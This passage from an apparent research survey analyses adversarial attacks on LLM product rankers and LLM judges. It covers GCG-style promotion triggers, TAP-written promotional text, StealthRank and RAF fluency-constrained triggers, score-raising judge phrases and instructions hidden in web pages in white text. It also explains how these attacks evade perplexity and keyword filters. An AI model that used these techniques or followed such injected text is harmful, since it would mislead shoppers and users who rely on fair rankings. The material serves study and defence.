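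The target string is "1." followed by the product's name, instead of the agreeing opening used in jailbreaks. The search is otherwise much the same. GCG starts from a row of asterisks and runs for 2,000 rounds. To measure the effect, Kumar and Lakkaraju generated 200 replies with the trigger and 200 without it, then ranked the products by where each was first mentioned.

They promoted two of the machines. ColdBrew Master cost $199, and the model almost never recommended it to someone who wanted an affordable machine. After 100 rounds of GCG, it was the top recommendation. QuickBrew Express cost $89 and usually ranked second. Its rank dropped for a while during the search, then reached first place within 1,000 rounds and stayed there.

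In an example reply, the model writes a polite sentence before its list, so the reply doesn't open with the target string. The model still lists ColdBrew Master first and calls it "relatively inexpensive", although the cheapest product in the prompt cost $29. The trigger evidently affected the recommendation itself, rather than only forcing fixed words at the start of the reply.

These results depended on the order in which the prompt listed the products. Kumar and Lakkaraju had used the same order in the search and the test, but a real shopping assistant may list products in a different order each time. When they shuffled the list for each of the 200 tests, ColdBrew Master ranked higher with the trigger than without it in about 40% of cases. In about 60% its rank didn't change, and in a few it fell. QuickBrew Express fell about as often as it rose, so its trigger didn't help on average.

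If the products are always listed in the same order, the text before and after the trigger never changes, and the search can find tokens that work only beside that text. Kumar and Lakkaraju tried to prevent this by shuffling the products in every round of GCG. In tests with shuffled lists, the resulting triggers raised the rank of both machines considerably more often than triggers found with a fixed order, and rarely lowered it. Ten products can be listed in 3,628,800 orders, and a search of 2,000 rounds covers at most 2,000 of them, so the triggers must also have worked in orders the search had not tried.

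Kumar and Lakkaraju's study was small, with two products and one request, and it tested an open model but no commercial ones. They compared the entry containing the trigger with the unaltered entry, but not with one containing random tokens of the same length, so the results don't show how much of the change came from adding odd text of any kind.

### Getting a higher mark

The essay-scoring models that Singla and colleagues attacked in 2021 had been trained on marked essays. By 2024, many researchers instead asked a general language model to judge texts, either by scoring each from 1 to 5 or by choosing the better of two. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for a short phrase that would make the model rate any text more favourably when added to it.

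Their search builds the phrase one word at a time. It tries every word in a large English word list at the end of a set of sample texts and keeps the one that gives the highest average score. It then fixes that word in place and tries the whole list again for the next position. The search needs no gradients, but like BEAST, it can't change an earlier word.

Testing every word on the list takes a lot of computation. Testing 20,000 words on 40 texts each would take 800,000 model runs to add one word, and 3.2 million to build a four-word phrase. Raina and colleagues reduced the computation by using only 40 summaries of news articles, or 24 replies from conversations, and by running the search on FlanT5-xl, a small model with 3 billion parameters. They then tried the phrases on larger judges.

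The search tries to raise the judge's expected score, which is the average of its possible scores weighted by their probabilities. If the judge gives the scores 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected score is 3.4. A word that moves a probability of 0.1 from 3 to 4 raises this to 3.5. The search can therefore detect small improvements even when the judge's most likely answer stays the same.

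The table shows the effect of four-word phrases on FlanT5-xl, measured on texts that weren't used in the search. For pairwise comparisons, the figure is the average probability that the judge prefers the text with the phrase.

| What the judge assessed | Score without phrase | Score with phrase | Preference without phrase | Preference with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall quality | 3.73 | 4.74 | 50% | 51% |
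| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 | 4.35 | 50% | 57% |
| Conversation, overall quality | 2.93 | 4.63 | 50% | 54% |
| Conversation, continuity | 3.02 | 4.32 | 50% | 54% |

Each news article had 16 summaries, so the average rank without a phrase was 8.5. When the judge scored the summaries for overall quality, adding the phrase to one of them moved it to an average rank of 1.03, so it almost always came first. When the judge compared summaries in pairs, the phrase improved the average rank only to 7.96.

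Raina and colleagues suggest that a comparison is harder to manipulate because the phrase has to work whatever the other text is. They also tested whether the difficulty comes from their judge comparing each pair in both orders, which it does to cancel out any preference for the text listed first. The phrase then has to make the judge answer "A" when the altered text comes first and "B" when it comes second. Always putting the altered text in the same position should have made the attack much easier, but it helped only slightly, so the double comparison can't be the main reason.

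The judge's accuracy doesn't seem to explain the difference either. FlanT5-xl was much better at comparing summaries than at scoring them, but for continuity in conversations the two methods agreed with human judgements about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.44 and 0.43. The phrase still raised the continuity scores by 1.3 points and barely affected the comparisons. Pairwise judging therefore does protect against the phrase here, but comparing 16 summaries in both orders takes 240 model runs, while scoring them takes 16.

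The phrases often transferred to other judges, but less reliably than the paper's abstract suggests. For conversations, they raised the scores given by nearly all the models tested, especially for continuity. Results for summaries were mixed. The four-word phrase for overall quality raised Llama-2-7B's average score from 3.74 to 4.44, but lowered Mistral-7B's from 1.92 to 1.83 and GPT-3.5's from 3.76 to 3.52. Shorter phrases generally worked better on GPT-3.5, and Raina and colleagues think the later words may have overfitted to FlanT5-xl.

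They also report that GCG was less effective than their greedy search, but they started GCG from phrases that the greedy search had already found. For overall quality, GCG worsened the average rank from 1.03 to 2.42 for summaries and from 1.07 to 3.56 for conversations, while the results for pairwise comparisons hardly changed. The starting phrases already ranked first almost every time, so GCG had little room to improve them. The test shows that GCG can make a good phrase worse, but not how the two methods compare when they start from the same neutral seed.

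The phrases were mostly real words, many of them rare terms of praise, and were hard to detect by perplexity. Raina and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on a set of texts, half of which contained a phrase. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that contained a phrase with the share of phrases caught. The filter scored between about 0.70 and 0.82, which they call fairly effective, but flagging every text would have scored 0.67. For one two-word phrase, the filter caught 99% of the altered texts, but only 54% of the texts it flagged were altered, which is hardly better than flagging every text.

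### Promotion text written by another model

Someone promoting a product can also have a language model write the added text. *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tested this on real product pages from manufacturers' websites, covering 50 product categories with eight brands in each. Unlike the coffee machines, these products might have appeared in the models' training data.

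They first measured what affects a model's ranking when nobody is trying to manipulate it. They rewrote each page so that it described a competitor's product, then compared the rankings of different combinations of product and page. GPT-4 Turbo's rankings depended heavily on the product's name and very little on the page's text. Llama 3 70B's depended on the name in some categories and on the page in others. All the models tended to rank products higher when they were listed early in the prompt, which helps explain why the coffee-machine triggers were so sensitive to order.

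Pfrommer and colleagues then tried to promote the lowest-ranked product in each category by adding text to the start of its page. They adapted the jailbreak method TAP, whose search forms a tree:

1. One language model, the writing model, produces several versions of the added text.
2. The program puts each version on the page, asks the recommending model for two replies and records where the product is mentioned.
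3. It keeps the versions with the best average position.
4. The writing model sees the earlier attempts and their results, reasons about what to improve, and writes several new versions of each survivor.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until one version nearly always puts the product first or the search reaches its depth limit.

Pfrommer and colleagues use a beam search like BEAST's, but each step replaces a whole passage instead of a token. The search needs only the text of the model's replies. A product gets 8 points for being mentioned first, 7 for second and so on, and none if the model leaves it out. This score rewards a move from seventh place to fourth, unlike the probability of a target string that puts the product first. The score is noisy because each version gets only two replies. The researchers say they kept the search small to save money.

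| Recommending model | Average gain in points | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.13 | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 58% |
| Sonar Large Online | 2.89 | 54% |

The last column shows the gain as a percentage of the distance to first place. A product that rose from 2 points to 7 would have gained five of a possible six points, or 83%.

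The added text raised products' rankings more with GPT-4 Turbo than with GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the more capable model was easier to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo's rankings changed a lot even though they had depended little on the ordinary content of the pages. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that models trained to follow instructions may react to anything that looks like an instruction, wherever it appears in the input. If so, the added text worked more as an instruction to the model than as an argument for the product.

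Pfrommer and colleagues also tested the texts written for GPT-4 Turbo on Sonar Large Online, a commercial model from the search company Perplexity that can read web pages. They put the texts on their own web pages and gave Sonar the links, without optimizing the texts for Sonar. The promoted products still rose by almost three places on average. Because they chose the pages Sonar read, the test didn't cover retrieval. They saw similar effects in Perplexity's full search tool but couldn't measure them systematically.

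## How promotion differs from jailbreaking as a search problem

Kumar and Lakkaraju adapted a jailbreak search to promote coffee machines by changing little more than the target string. But a seller using such a trigger knows less about the model's input than a jailbreaker does, has competitors, and wants an output that nobody trained the model to avoid. These differences affect how hard the search is and which methods can carry it out.

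### The two losses side by side

In a jailbreak, the searcher adds a trigger $t$ to a request $r$ and tries to make an agreeing opening likely. Zou and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{jailbreak}}(t) = -\log p(\text{agreeing opening} \mid r \oplus t).$$

For promotion, the input contains a whole list of items, which may appear in any order. Let $x_k(t)$ be the input with the items in the $k$-th of $K$ orders and the trigger inside the promoted item's description. The loss is then

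$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{promotion}}(t) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} -\log p(\text{"1. [item]"} \mid x_k(t)).$$

Kumar and Lakkaraju's program draws one new order in each round instead of computing the full average, so each round gives a noisy estimate of that average.

Averaging the losses is different from averaging the probabilities. Suppose an item has a 0.19 chance of first place in half of the orders and a 0.01 chance in the other half. Its average chance is 0.1, which corresponds to a loss of 2.3, but its average loss is (1.66 + 4.61) / 2 = 3.13. Adding 0.05 to the chance lowers the loss by 1.79 in the bad orders and 0.23 in the good ones. The search therefore favours triggers that help in the orders where the item does badly, which suits a seller who can't choose the order.

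Pfrommer and colleagues state the goal more generally, as maximizing the expected ranking score over random prompt layouts and random replies. They note that a seller might instead care only about first place, as in the loss above.

### How far each search has to go

The table compares two starting points. The probabilities are invented.

| | Item in first place | Agreeing opening |
|---|---|---|
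| Starting probability | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Starting loss | 2.3 | 13.8 |
| Increase needed to reach a probability of 0.5 | 5 times | 500,000 times |
| Drop in loss needed | 1.6 | 13.1 |

If every swap that the search kept doubled the probability, promotion would take three swaps and the jailbreak 19.

The gap matters even more to a searcher who sees only text. An item with a one-in-ten chance of coming first has about a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten replies, so the searcher can start comparing triggers by counting how often the item comes first. The agreeing opening would appear about once in a million replies, so nearly every count would be zero. If real gaps look like this, a promotion search can start from text alone, while a jailbreak search needs output probabilities, a surrogate model or a seed that already partly works.

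A real item's starting chance of ranking first can be much lower than one in ten. One of Kumar and Lakkaraju's coffee machines usually ranked second but never came first in 200 replies without a trigger. That would be unlikely if its chance were above about 1.5%, so its starting loss was probably at least 4.2. In *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of promotion methods, 9% of items ranked first with their original descriptions. That average had to be near one in ten whatever the ranker preferred, because the study included every item in each list of seven to ten and only one can come first.

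The format of the reply can add to the loss too. A chat model often writes a polite sentence before its list. If an item has a one-in-ten chance of heading the list, but only 1% of replies open with the list, the loss for "1. [item]" starts at 6.9 instead of 2.3. Part of the search then goes into getting the model to skip the opening sentence. This problem is smaller for an LLM ranker whose prompt asks for a bare list.

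Published searches on Llama-2 are consistent with the expectation that promotion is easier than jailbreaking. GCG moved one coffee machine from almost never recommended to first place in 100 rounds, while Zou and colleagues' 500-round runs produced jailbreaks for 56% of requests. However, the promotion result covers only one product in a fixed list, and neither paper reports the starting probabilities.

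### Refusal training and training on untrusted text

Refusal training makes a model unlikely to begin its response by agreeing to certain kinds of request, and a jailbreak search has to reverse that. A developer can't prevent promotion in the same way, by training the model never to put kettle B first, because kettle B is sometimes the best choice. Putting it first is wrong only if the model does so because of the trigger.

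Evidence suggests that models with refusal training are still easy to influence as rankers. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended an earlier study of instructions hidden in documents. They added a handwritten instruction to passages that a model had not chosen as the most relevant. One version told the model to select the passage, and the other redefined what counted as relevant. With either version, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B switched to the altered passage about 99% of the time or more when comparing two passages.

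Larger models were generally easier to influence. With the direct instruction at the end of the passage, the success rate on the Gemma-3 family was 16% for the model with 1 billion parameters, 61% for 4 billion, 96% for 12 billion and 99% for 27 billion. The attack may have rarely worked on the smallest model because that model could hardly rank at all. In a separate test, it ranked much worse than the keyword method BM25. The trend was less regular in the Qwen3 family, where the instruction that redefined relevance worked on 75% of comparisons at 0.6 billion parameters, 3% at 1.7 billion and 98% at 14 billion.

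Two models from the older Flan-T5 family followed the instructions only about 3% of the time on average. Yin and colleagues attribute this to how these models process text and were pre-trained, not to safety training. They did not compare the same model before and after refusal training, and their instructions were handwritten, not found by search. Their results show that refusal training does not prevent this kind of promotion, but it may still have some effect.

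Training that teaches the model to separate instructions from data is more relevant. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) describes two versions. In one, developers train the model to distinguish instructions from the material it is supposed to process. In the other, called an instruction hierarchy, they train it to give some sources of instructions priority over others. A ranker trained either way should treat "rank kettle B first" in a product description as part of the description, not as an order.

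But the ranker still has to read the description for its facts, so Nestaas and colleagues expect that such training may not stop text that persuades without giving an instruction. They tested this with plugins, outside services that a chatbot can choose to call. Calling a news plugin the best source on the internet did not make the chatbot prefer it, but wildly exaggerated claims did, even without an instruction to select it. On search engines, explicit instructions worked best, though greeting the model by name and praising the product was sometimes enough.

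Nestaas and colleagues could not test the defences because the systems they studied were commercial and closed. They warn that researchers had rarely tested such defences against attackers who adapt to them. It is hard to predict how this training would affect a garbled trigger, which may contain no readable instruction or claim about the product.

### Who writes the text and what they can't see

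A jailbreaker is the model's user, who writes the request, adds the trigger and wants the answer. In promotion, a shopper writes the query, the platform writes the system prompt, and each seller writes one description. The model is supposed to help the shopper, who usually doesn't know that a seller has added a trigger.

*SCI-Defense* (2026), which proposes a way to detect manipulated listings, assumes that the seller can rewrite or extend one listing but can't change the query, the other listings or the ranker. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025), which introduced the promotion method RAF, also edits only the promoted item and tests it with the list in random order. The table shows how these conditions affect the search.

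| Part of the input | In a jailbreak | In promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Request or query | The searcher writes it | A shopper writes it later |
| Competing items | None | Rivals write them and a retriever selects them |
| Place of the trigger | The searcher chooses it within their own message | It depends on where the platform lists the item |
| System prompt | Known on an open model run locally, usually hidden on a commercial service | Usually hidden |

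The trigger's position can change how often it works. When Yin and colleagues asked Qwen3 models to pick the best of four passages, the instruction that redefined relevance usually worked about 20 percentage points more often at the end of a passage than at the start. With two passages, position mostly made little difference. A seller can choose where to put the trigger in their own description, but not where that description appears in the list.

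Some jailbreakers also face a hidden system prompt, but someone attacking a chatbot can test a trigger under the real prompt, read the reply and try again. A seller can do this only if the platform lets them test draft descriptions on the ranker, or if they publish each draft and wait for the platform to start using it.

In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to reconstruct the hidden prompt of a recommender that predicts a user's next purchase from earlier ones. A language model looks at examples of purchase histories and suggests instructions that could have produced the observed choices. The program scores each suggestion by how well a surrogate recommender predicts the next purchase when given that instruction. It keeps the best suggestion, combines the top two, has a language model vary others, and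 repeats until the best score stops improving.

The program also trains the surrogate on altered purchase histories, using the real recommender's answers as labels. This requires a limited number of queries and no access to probabilities. The seller can then use the surrogate to revise the product's text.

Zhao and colleagues report that their method beat earlier ones at making unpopular items more visible. But the method also creates fake accounts with plausible purchase histories, so the overall gain doesn't show how much the text achieved alone. The reconstructed prompt may also differ from the real wording, since it only has to make the surrogate behave similarly.

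Promotion also depends on retrieval, because a trigger that would raise a page's ranking is useless to a seller if it keeps the page out of the search results. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore limited what they could add to a page so that its embedding would stay close to the original and the retriever would still return it. Their preliminary checks suggested that the additions changed the embeddings little.

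An attacker who controls only one text can use it to promote another. Nestaas and colleagues added an instruction to one web page for Bing's chatbot to cite a particular newspaper and ignore the others. This worked at most 25% of the time, compared with at least 95% when a page promoted itself. It worked best when the page with the instruction came last in the results. In 80% of the successful cases, Bing did not mention that page, so the newspaper's owner could deny any involvement.

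### What a universal trigger has to cover

Anyone can copy a universal jailbreak trigger and use it with their own request. A promotion trigger is tied to one item because the target string contains the item's name, so a rival who copied it would have no reason to expect it to promote their own product.

The trigger has to work for queries, competitors, orderings and system prompts that the seller has not seen. Covering five wordings of a query, four sets of competitors, 100 orderings and three possible system prompts would take 6,000 inputs, compared with the 25 requests that Zou and colleagues used to find a universal trigger. A program can draw a random sample of the 6,000 in each round, but sampling makes the loss noisy, so small improvements are harder to detect.

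The wording of the query can affect how well a promotion attack works. In one of Nestaas and colleagues' tests, the attacker's camera was the only product mentioned in 36% of replies when the attacker's text closely matched the user's request, compared with 0% to 9% when it did not. They still considered their attacks robust to changes in wording overall. A seller needs to cover only queries about one kind of product, a narrower task than making a model comply with any harmful request.

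### Text that people also read

A jailbreak trigger can be gibberish because only the person who typed it sees it, although filters may catch it. But shoppers read product descriptions, so *SCI-Defense* assumes that a seller prefers fluent text. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* likewise aims for short additions that look plausible to users. Zhao and colleagues criticise earlier promotion methods for distorting descriptions so much that users or moderators could easily notice.

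Requiring fluent text rules out some strings with a low promotion loss, so the search may have to settle for a weaker effect.

However, the seller can sometimes hide the text. Nestaas and colleagues put instructions on web pages in tiny white letters, which the search engines read but visitors did not see. Users usually don't see plugin descriptions at all. So the need for fluent text depends on where the seller publishes, since the owner of a website can hide text more easily than a seller who fills in a form on a marketplace.

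### Judging an answer and reading off a rank

Researchers need a person or a language model to decide whether a jailbreak produced a harmful answer, and these judges make many mistakes. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that the order of products in a reply is exact by comparison, and a program can usually determine it from where each product is first mentioned.

This also makes the search's objective more direct than in jailbreaking, where a model can start by agreeing and then refuse. If a model answers a ranking request with "1. Kettle B", kettle B is already in first place.

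Rank is harder to measure in free text. Bing and Perplexity often summarised every product before recommending one, so the first product mentioned was not always the recommended one. Nestaas and colleagues instead searched for phrases such as "I recommend" followed by the product's name. If they found no such phrase, they counted citations. They checked hundreds of replies by hand and considered the method accurate enough for their claims.

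Invalid replies also complicate the measurement of success. Yin and colleagues, following the earlier study, calculated success rates only from replies in the required format. In one test where Llama-3.3-70B had to rank a full list, about 29% of its replies were invalid. A platform might discard such replies or show something else, so a seller's success rate may differ from the published one.

An exact rank is also useful mainly to someone who knows the rank before the change. Pfrommer and colleagues note that a person reading a recommendation usually can't tell whether the model has been deceived, because they don't know what order the original pages would have produced. Filters that look for harmful content in replies don't help much either, because a manipulated list of kettles, unlike a harmful answer, looks ordinary.

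### Rivals who use the same method

Promotion is competitive because only one item can be first, whereas one person's jailbreak does not stop another person's from working, at least until the developer responds. Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing and Perplexity to choose among four products and varied how many of the product pages contained manipulative text. The owner of a page without such text could get more recommendations by adding it, regardless of how many other pages already had it. But when many owners added it, all of them received fewer recommendations than if nobody had.

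This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all make it. As an invented example, suppose two sellers each get 40 recommendations per 100 queries when both are honest. If only one manipulates the model, that seller gets 60 and the other gets 10. If both do, each gets 25. Each seller therefore gets more recommendations by manipulating, whatever the other does, but when both manipulate, each gets fewer than if both had been honest.

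In the experiments, the total could fall because the model did not have to recommend anything. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers used through Perplexity, often declined to recommend anything when several pages tried to manipulate it. When several news plugins made exaggerated claims, it mostly chose a neutral plugin or none. Promotion can therefore lead to refusals even though the user's request is harmless, because the model is reacting to the other text.

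A ranker that must return every item in order always puts one first, so it can't reduce the total number of high positions that sellers compete for. If every seller manipulated it equally well, they might all keep roughly the same ranks after paying for the searches. The shopper would still be worse off if the order depended less on the products.

Nestaas and colleagues used handwritten text, so their experiments don't show how triggers found by search would affect each other. A trigger optimised against descriptions without triggers may fail when rival sellers add their own. A seller could include rival triggers in the search, but would have to guess what they look like.

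*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models the same conflict as an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Sellers weigh the gain from an attack against its cost and future losses, including damage to the whole market. In this model, limiting how often attacks succeed does little to reduce the incentive to attack. The paper suggests making attacks more expensive and rewarding sellers for long-term honesty. These conclusions depend on the model's assumptions about how sellers behave.

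### One search problem or two?

Ben-Tov and Sharif argue that all discrete search methods "solve an identical algorithmic problem", whatever the application. They say that separate code for each field has kept improvements in jailbreaking from reaching research on document retrieval, where people still mostly use weaker methods. Their own comparison supports their argument, since methods ranked almost the same for jailbreaks and retrieval (a correlation of 0.94).

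Ben-Tov and Sharif acknowledge that their comparison centres on jailbreaks and extends only to embedding models, and it did not include an LLM ranker. A retriever scores each passage separately, so the trigger is not processed alongside competing descriptions, in a changing list order or under a hidden ranking prompt, as it would be with an LLM ranker.

On the other view, which method works depends on these conditions. Nimase and colleagues found that triggers optimised with gradients on the ranker's own weights promoted items least when the ranking prompt was one the search had not used. A method that could query the ranker under its actual prompt did best. But the methods differed in the information they had as well as in how they searched. Nimase and colleagues think gradient methods might catch up if the triggers were optimised on the actual prompt or on many prompts.

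The two views are partly about different questions. Once the searcher has chosen a loss and a set of inputs, GCG works the same way whether the target string is the opening of a compliant reply or a product's name, and a method that lowers one loss quickly will probably lower the other quickly too. But a low loss under the wrong prompt may be of little use. This is a bigger problem for a seller, who must guess the prompt, the query and the competing products, than for a jailbreaker who tests triggers directly on the target model.

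If this is right, methods given the actual prompt should rank in a similar order for promotion and jailbreaking, and transfer across prompts should matter more the less the searcher knows. A direct test would run the same methods on an LLM ranker with and without access to the actual prompt during the search. If their order differed from the order in jailbreaking only when the prompt was unavailable, the difference between the two problems would come from what the searcher knows rather than from the search itself.

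### Is promotion more benign?

Kumar and Lakkaraju describe promotion as a "more benign" use of jailbreak methods because the seller wants to attract customers rather than cause physical harm or steal data. They also call for safeguards, warning that promotion could give sellers an unfair advantage. "More benign" describes the seller's motive better than the effect on other people.

Someone who jailbreaks a model knows they have manipulated it, but a buyer who asked for an affordable coffee machine and saw the $199 one recommended first would not know that a seller had manipulated the advice. If many sellers did this, the ranker could become useless. Yin and colleagues added instructions to every irrelevant passage among the 100 that a keyword search returned. Llama-3.3-70B's score for ranking quality, where 1 is a perfect order, fell from 0.73 to between 0.07 and 0.30. The keyword search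 alone scored 0.51, so users would have gotten better rankings without the language model.

Promoting one item can directly reduce how often its competitors are recommended. When Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing to choose between two similar invented cameras, it recommended both every time. After they added manipulative text to one camera's page, that camera was 2.5 times as likely to be recommended as the other. It had already appeared in every reply, so its advantage came entirely from the other camera being recommended less often. Sellers can also use such text to attack rivals, for example by claiming that another website is unsafe.

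Pfrommer and colleagues expect less interest in jailbreaking commercial models, because people can get harmful content from open models on rented computers. Sellers, by contrast, have a lasting financial reason to manipulate rankings. Pfrommer and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $80 billion for the existing search-engine optimisation industry. Promotion could therefore happen much more often than jailbreaking, although a single harmful answer may do far more damage than a single bad recommendation.

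Some promotion is legitimate, and the line between it and manipulation is unclear. Search engines encourage website owners to describe their pages well and match the words people search for. Nestaas and colleagues found that matching the query also influences language models, even when the claims are false, so a platform would have to check the claims to tell honest descriptions from false ones. The original ranking may also be unfair to newcomers. When an invented camera competed with established brands, Bing recommended it 34% of the time without manipulation and 59% with it, compared with 58% for the real cameras. Nestaas and colleagues suggest that the familiar brand names explained the original gap. If so, a good camera from an unknown company would also be at a disadvantage.

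## 2025: promotion triggers made to read like ordinary text

Shoppers and perplexity filters can spot garbled text in a product description. *StealthRank* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) measured the perplexity of triggers from STS, the GCG-based method Kumar and Lakkaraju used to promote coffee machines. The averages ranged from about 1,700 to 196,000, depending on the ranker and the products.

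A language model can write fluent promotional text instead, as in TAP. But the model tends to use phrases like "top choice", which a simple word filter can catch. In the same tests, between 50% and 76% of TAP's texts contained at least one term from a list of promotional terms. Three later methods make readability part of the search. StealthRank and RAF promote products in an LLM ranker's list, and adversarial decoding promotes documents in a retriever's results.

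### StealthRank: three goals in one score

StealthRank combines three goals in a single number, the energy, which the search tries to make small. With the published weights, the energy is

$$E = 50\,E_{\text{rank}} + E_{\text{fluency}} + 5\,E_{\text{words}}.$$

The rank term is the usual loss for a target string such as "1." followed by the product's name. The fluency term is low when each token is one that the language model would expect after the tokens before it. The last term penalises words such as "top", "rank" and "recommend". (The formula in the paper gives this term the opposite sign, but Tang and colleagues describe it as a penalty, and it acts as one in their tests.)

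Unlike GCG, StealthRank does not search discrete text. Like ADC, it uses a continuous relaxation, in which each position holds a mixture of tokens, such as 60% "quiet" and 40% "steel". The program stores a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax turns these scores into shares. Scores can change by tiny amounts, so the program can follow the gradient directly. The approach comes from *COLD Decoding* (2022), which introduced a way to generate text under several constraints at once. A run of StealthRank goes as follows:

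1. Give a language model the product's description and ask it for text that would put the product first. Use its predictions as the starting scores.
2. Compute the gradient of the energy with respect to all the scores.
3. Move every score a small step in the direction that lowers the energy, and add some random noise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 2,000 rounds, with less noise as the run goes on.
5. Convert the mixtures into real tokens by taking the token with the highest score at each position.

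Gradient steps with added noise are known as Langevin dynamics. The noise helps the search leave places where no small step lowers the energy.

Step 5 can undo much of the progress. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the two tokens were at 1 and 4, and the loss was lowest at 2. A mixture of two-thirds of the first and one-third of the second lies at 2, where the loss is zero. Converting it to the token with the larger share moves it back to 1, where the loss is 1. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) explains how COLD's own conversion protects fluency. At each position, a language model lists its most likely next tokens, and the program picks whichever of these has the highest score in the mixture. Tang and colleagues mention only a greedy conversion.

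Xing, Li and colleagues, who developed RAF, report in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* that this mismatch affects StealthRank's results. As a run continued, the mixture's loss kept falling, but the converted text often became less readable and less effective. The best texts frequently came from early rounds.

### How well StealthRank did in its own tests

Tang and colleagues used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as rankers. The models ranked Kumar and Lakkaraju's fictional coffee machines, cameras and books in lists of ten, and products from Pfrommer and colleagues' collection in lists of eight. Tang and colleagues put the promoted product last in the list during the search and at a random position in the tests. The table gives its average rank in the lists of ten, where the average of all ten ranks is 5.5.

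| Ranker | StealthRank | TAP | STS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.46 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.46 | 4.30 | 5.40 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 2.10 | 2.10 | 4.50 |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.50 | 2.40 | 5.80 |

In the lists of eight, StealthRank's average rank was between 1.87 and 2.39, slightly better than TAP's on three of the four rankers. Both rival methods were at a disadvantage. STS tested only 20 candidates per round, while GCG's default is 512. TAP relied on small models that handled its long prompts poorly and often replied in the wrong format, so Tang and colleagues reran it until the output was valid.

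StealthRank's triggers had average perplexities between 51 and 110, far below STS's but above TAP's 13 to 35. Between 10% and 48% of them contained a promotional term, a smaller share than of TAP's texts. Despite their moderate perplexity, many of the examples in the paper are strings of half-finished phrases. In 183 comparisons covering nine products, human judges found StealthRank's text more fluent and persuasive than STS's, and less manipulative, but STS was easy to beat because it produces gibberish.

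The triggers were also fragile. Tang and colleagues show two cases in which changing a word or two moved a product from first place to not being mentioned.

### RAF: one readable token at a time

Xing and colleagues posted RAF (Rank Anything First) in October 2025 and presented it at ACL, a language-processing conference, in July 2026. RAF works with real tokens throughout and builds the trigger from left to right. At each new position, it starts with a random token and improves on it in two stages.

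The first stage makes a shortlist. The program uses the gradient to estimate each token's effect on the target loss, as GCG does. It also takes the language model's probability for each token as the next word of the description. It adds the two scores, with a heavy weight on rank, and keeps the best 512 tokens.

The second stage computes the exact losses for each shortlisted token $x$ and combines them:

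$$\mathcal{L}(x) = 40\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(x) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}}(x), \qquad w = 2 \times \frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}$$

The target loss is the usual minus log-likelihood, averaged over the tokens of the product's name. The readability loss is minus the log of the token's own probability. The entropy $H$ measures how spread out the model's predictions for the next word are. It is zero if the model is certain of the next word and $H_{\max}$ if all words are equally likely. The weight $w$ is therefore close to 2 when the model strongly expects a particular word, and close to 0 when almost anything could follow. Xing and colleagues adopted this rule because a fixed weight favoured either rank or readability at every position.

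Suppose a description ends with "This kettle has a", and the entropy is half its maximum, so $w = 1$. The table compares three candidates for the next token, with invented losses and probabilities.

| Token | Target loss | Probability as next word | Readability loss | Combined loss | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lid" | 0.50 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 21.61 | 28% |
| "steel" | 0.42 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 20.71 | 68% |
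| a meaningless fragment | 0.30 | 0.00001 | 11.51 | 23.51 | 4% |

Optimising for rank alone would select the fragment, and optimising for readability alone would select "lid". RAF's combined loss is lowest for "steel", which helps the ranking more than "lid" and still reads naturally. If the entropy were a tenth of its maximum, $w$ would be 1.8, and with the same rank and readability losses, "lid" would have the lowest combined loss instead, at 22.90 against 23.84.

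The program then draws a token at random using softmax weights, which the last column shows for a temperature of 1. It repeats both stages at the same position until the best candidate or the loss stabilizes. Then it fixes the token and moves to the next position, so, like BEAST, it can't revise earlier tokens.

Xing and colleagues tested RAF on the lists of ten products, with the same four rankers and triggers of 30 tokens. They shuffled the list for each of ten runs. RAF had the best average rank in all twelve combinations of ranker and product type, between 2.36 and 5.33. Camera triggers made on Llama-3.1-8B also worked on the other three open models, with an average rank of 3.37 on Llama and between 3.32 and 3.92 on the others.

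The same triggers averaged 5.76 on GPT-5.1, a commercial model from OpenAI. Xing and colleagues describe this as partial effectiveness, though they do not claim that RAF works reliably on closed models. They put the average without a trigger at 5.5, so the result shows no promotion.

Human judges found RAF's text more fluent than StealthRank's in 84% of comparisons and less fluent in 10%. When asked which text looked manipulative, they chose StealthRank's 77% of the time and RAF's 6%. The judges did not see descriptions without a trigger, so the test doesn't show whether a shopper would notice RAF's additions.

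RAF typically fails in two ways. When the model strongly predicts how a description will continue, readability outweighs ranking in the search, which may then add a smooth sentence that doesn't improve the product's ranking. In other cases, the search adds nearly the same stock phrases to different products, such as a mention of a stainless steel body. Each phrase looks harmless alone, but a platform could find the repetition by comparing listings.

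### The same method with very different scores

Xing and colleagues also tested StealthRank and got very different results from Tang and colleagues, although the two papers share an author. The table gives average ranks for coffee machines.

| Ranker | RAF, tested by Xing and colleagues | StealthRank, tested by Xing and colleagues | StealthRank, tested by Tang and colleagues |
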